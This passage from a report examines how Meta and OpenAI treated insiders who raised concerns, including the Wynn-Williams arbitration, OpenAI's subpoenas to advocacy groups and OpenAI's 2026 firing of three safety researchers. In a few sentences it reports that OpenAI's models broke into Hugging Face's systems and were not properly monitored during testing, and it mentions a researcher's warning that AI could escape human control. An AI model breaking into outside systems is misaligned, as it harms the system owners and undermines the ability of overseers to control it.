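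The order was still in force on 9 April, when she testified before the Judiciary Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism, which Hawley chaired. She told the senators that Meta had built censorship tools because it hoped to enter the Chinese market, and had briefed Chinese officials on new technology, including AI. Hawley said Meta was threatening her with $50,000 in damages for each time she disparaged it. Meta described her testimony as "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims".

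Meta had started the arbitration over the book, not the testimony. It is not publicly known to have sought damages for anything Wynn-Williams told the subcommittee, but the dispute continued. In September 2025 the British MP Louise Haigh told Parliament that Wynn-Williams was close to bankruptcy. Press reports at the time said Wynn-Williams had not yet had to pay Meta any damages. Legal costs and the threat of a large award can do serious harm even if the company never collects damages.

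Wynn-Williams's case is the best evidence that Saunders was right to worry about his exit agreement. Meta used a promise more than seven years old, and did so before an arbitrator, so no court had to decide in public whether the promise was enforceable. By the time Saunders testified, however, OpenAI had told most former staff that it was releasing them from such promises, so he was better protected than she was on that point.

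### The Meta researchers' documents

In September 2025 the subcommittee that had heard Saunders and the others, by then chaired by Blackburn, heard two more insiders, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, who had studied the users of Meta's virtual reality products. They accused the company of suppressing research into harm to children, and Sattizahn said he was told to delete evidence that adults had sexually propositioned children.

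Their law firm was Whistleblower Aid, a nonprofit that had also represented Frances Haugen. The firm had helped a group of current and former Meta employees give Congress a large collection of internal documents, and The Washington Post reported on the documents the day before the hearing. Senators could therefore prepare questions about particular instructions and studies, which they could not have done in 2024.

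Meta called the claims "nonsense" and said the whistleblowers had selected documents to create a false impression. It added that since 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, in the division concerned. This reply was more specific than anything OpenAI said about Saunders's testimony. Once Congress has documents, a company finds it harder to deny that an event took place and has more reason to argue about whether it was typical. That argument is usually more useful to the public because the company has to produce its own evidence.

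An AI insider who has documents can still face legal risk, so a lawyer must still work out which papers the client may lawfully have and who may lawfully receive them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act can also protect some disclosures by Meta's staff, but it probably would not have protected Saunders if he had disclosed similar papers from OpenAI.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

An insider can also share information with an advocacy group and let the group speak to lawmakers. In 2025 OpenAI used its legal fight with Musk to demand documents from such groups. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which campaigned for California's SB 53, said a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a subpoena for his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog group called the Midas Project, received a similar demand in Oklahoma.

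OpenAI's Jason Kwon published the company's nine requests to Encode, and the blogger thezvi reproduced them in *OpenAI #15*. Several concerned Musk, who Encode says has never funded it. Two were much broader, covering all of Encode's documents and communications about SB 53 and all those about OpenAI's governance or structure. Neither mentioned former employees, but they would have covered any message in which a former employee discussed these subjects with Calvin.

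Johnston said the demand he received amounted to a request for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group, the Midas Project, had talked to about OpenAI's restructuring. An insider who had asked the group to pass a concern to a senator could have been on that list.

Kwon defended the subpoenas as "a routine step in litigation". He noted that Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, and said OpenAI wanted to know who was paying for Encode's work. He also said that lawyers normally start with broad requests and negotiate narrower ones, and that the process server had called Calvin beforehand to arrange a time.

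This is a fair account of how American litigation often works, and a company that suspects a rival of funding its critics may reasonably ask about that funding. But the account does not explain why OpenAI needed every message about SB 53. A demand limited to Musk's money and involvement would have answered Kwon's question. Calvin also received the subpoena while legislators were still debating the bill, and Encode had only three full-time employees to deal with the demand.

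Encode's lawyers objected, and Calvin said OpenAI never replied. Kwon later confirmed that the period for gathering evidence had closed with most of the questions unanswered. OpenAI apparently did not obtain any insider's messages from Calvin, who refused to hand over his private communications. But a former employee who read about the episode would have had good reason to be careful about what they wrote to an advocacy group.

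Joshua Achiam, who then led OpenAI's mission alignment team, criticised the subpoenas on X, writing that he was possibly risking his whole career. Four months later he was still at the company, with the title of chief futurist. One senior employee's experience is limited evidence, but it shows that OpenAI did not dismiss everyone who criticised it in public.

### The dismissals of October 2026

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems that July. OpenAI had asked METR, the nonprofit evaluator that had tested o1 in 2024, to examine the incident independently. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI.

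OpenAI told the press that all three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, but it gave few details. It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) quotes the company's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

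The three researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, gave their side in a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in separate posts on X. Their accounts differ, so it would be wrong to say that OpenAI dismissed all three for talking to METR.

Korbak said the company told him, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job", he wrote. According to the letter, the policies for such an investigation were still being developed while he was carrying it out, and he had tried to follow them as they stood.

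Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced models open to monitoring. He said he had consulted his managers, discussed the work with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed OpenAI had dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

OpenAI had given Wang access to an executive's email for recruiting and, she said, failed to remove it when she asked. By her account, which did not involve METR, she accidentally opened a sensitive message and told the executive within minutes.

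A further explanation emerged later that month. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research. The three say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. Disappearing messages are a common privacy setting, but they are also an obvious way to hide a leak. Because the messages are gone, they cannot be used to establish whether the researchers leaked anything.

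OpenAI may have good evidence that it has not published, and employers often avoid discussing individual dismissals. But it publicly accused three named people of misconduct without saying what they had done, which left their colleagues to guess. Korbak et al. wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and they asked the company to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) concluded that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

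The law offered them little help for contacts like Korbak's. He and Balesni had investigated a serious incident, so they were probably among the few employees California's SB 53 protects. But SB 53 does not cover reports to an outside evaluator like METR, which is neither a government authority nor part of OpenAI. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would not cover them either, if Congress passed it. They would have had a much better claim if OpenAI had dismissed them for raising the same concerns with their managers.

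Before the Senate hearing, OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in a similar dispute in April 2024. He said the main official reason was a memo he had shared with outside researchers after removing confidential information. *OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, reports his account that the company objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence in 2027 or 2028. Saunders had left OpenAI two months before the dismissal, which was public by the time he testified. It would have been a more relevant warning to his former colleagues than to Saunders, since he no longer had a job there to lose.

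### Congress asks about the dismissals

On 29 October, Representative Greg Casar of Texas and nineteen other House Democrats wrote to Altman about the dismissals. They asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to explain what the three had shared, with whom, and why this was a reason to dismiss them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies. They sent eleven sets of questions and asked for answers by 13 November.

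The lawmakers also raised a warning much like Saunders's testimony about release dates. Citing The New York Times, they wrote that two employees had told executives months before the Hugging Face incident that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing needed to move fast so the models could ship on time. Constantin reports that OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August.

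If the newspaper's account is right, the two employees tried internal channels without success, and Saunders's testimony looks more important in hindsight. Casar and his colleagues were in the House minority, so they could ask OpenAI for answers but could not issue a subpoena.

Lawmakers reacted faster to Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned publicly that AI could escape human control. BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reports that members of Congress were calling for new rules in response by 10 September. Julie Menin, the speaker of New York's city council, then asked him to testify at a hearing on 5 October alongside representatives of large AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). That arrangement would have helped the senators in 2024, when no one from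 OpenAI was at the hearing to answer Saunders.

### How the cases compare

The subpoenas are in the table because they could have exposed insiders, although the people who received them had never worked for OpenAI.

| Case | Current or former staff | Voluntary or compelled | Evidence | Counsel | Company's known reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Senate witnesses, 2024 | Three former employees and a former director | Apparently voluntary | Recollection and public material | Not known | No reprisal reported |
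| Court brief, 2025 | Twelve former employees | Voluntary | Recollection, including a sworn declaration | Lessig | Press statement |
| Wynn-Williams, 2025 | Former | Testified under an order limiting her criticism | Recollection and documents | Yes, in the arbitration | Arbitration over her book; public denial |
| Sattizahn and Savage, 2025 | Former, with some current staff supplying documents | Voluntary | Internal documents and recollection | Whistleblower Aid | Public denial |
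| Encode and the Midas Project, 2025 | Neither | OpenAI sought their records by subpoena | Messages and other documents | Yes, for Encode | The subpoenas themselves |
| Korbak, Wang and Balesni, 2026 | Current until dismissed | Contacts made as part of their work, by their account | Disputed | Not known | Dismissal |

The clearest difference is between current and former staff. OpenAI could quickly fire Korbak, but it would have needed a court or an arbitrator to punish Saunders, unless it used its control over the sale of his equity. The 2024 witnesses' apparently uneventful experience is therefore very weak evidence of what would have happened to an OpenAI employee who had testified with them.

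None of the companies in the table is known to have sued an insider over testimony to Congress. Witness privilege and fear of bad publicity may explain this, but there are too few cases to be confident. A company can also leave the testimony alone and pursue the witness over something said elsewhere, as Meta did with Wynn-Williams. Saunders was open to the same approach because he also gave interviews.

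A larger problem is that the table includes only people whose cases became public. An engineer who received a lawyer's letter in 2024 and decided not to contact the Senate would not be in it. If threats keep most people silent, the known cases will make speaking out look safer than it is. The table can also make speaking out look riskier than it is, because newspapers are more likely to report dismissals and lawsuits than an employee who raised a concern and kept her job.

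The later cases also happened under different conditions. By October 2026 OpenAI was dealing with a serious security incident and far more outside scrutiny than in 2024, so its dismissal of three people then does not show how it would have treated Saunders two years earlier. Meta's conduct is an even less reliable guide to what OpenAI would have done. These cases do show that the contract claims and dismissals insiders feared in 2024 were real possibilities, but not how likely they were.

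### Legal help since 2024

An AI insider preparing to testify today could get more help than Saunders could. AIWI offers confidential, anonymous conversations with people who know the industry, and helps insiders reach lawyers who work for free. It encourages them to get in touch before they face a crisis. Its Third Opinion service lets them put questions to independent experts without revealing confidential information. This is close to the agency Mitchell asked for, which would answer hypothetical questions, although a nonprofit cannot give an official ruling.

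Psst, another nonprofit, started a "digital safe" where technology workers can store encrypted information. Its lawyers can look for links between deposits, so someone who has seen one part of a problem may not have to come forward alone. Saunders said that hundreds of OpenAI engineers could have taken the company's models. A safe like this might have let several of them report that security weakness without any of them having to be first.

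These services also have to deal with the tactics OpenAI used in 2025. A conversation with an adviser at a nonprofit may not be privileged, and a company could try to subpoena the adviser's notes, so an insider should ask at the start whether a lawyer is involved and what records the service keeps. Advisers cannot stop an employer from dismissing someone or make a regulator act on a report.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades AI companies on whether they have stated that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements cannot prevent safety-related whistleblowing. AIWI reports that in the institute's January 2026 index, Anthropic scored ten out of ten on this measure, OpenAI and Google seven, and Meta and xAI zero. OpenAI was the only major AI company to have published its full whistleblowing policy, which it expanded that month.
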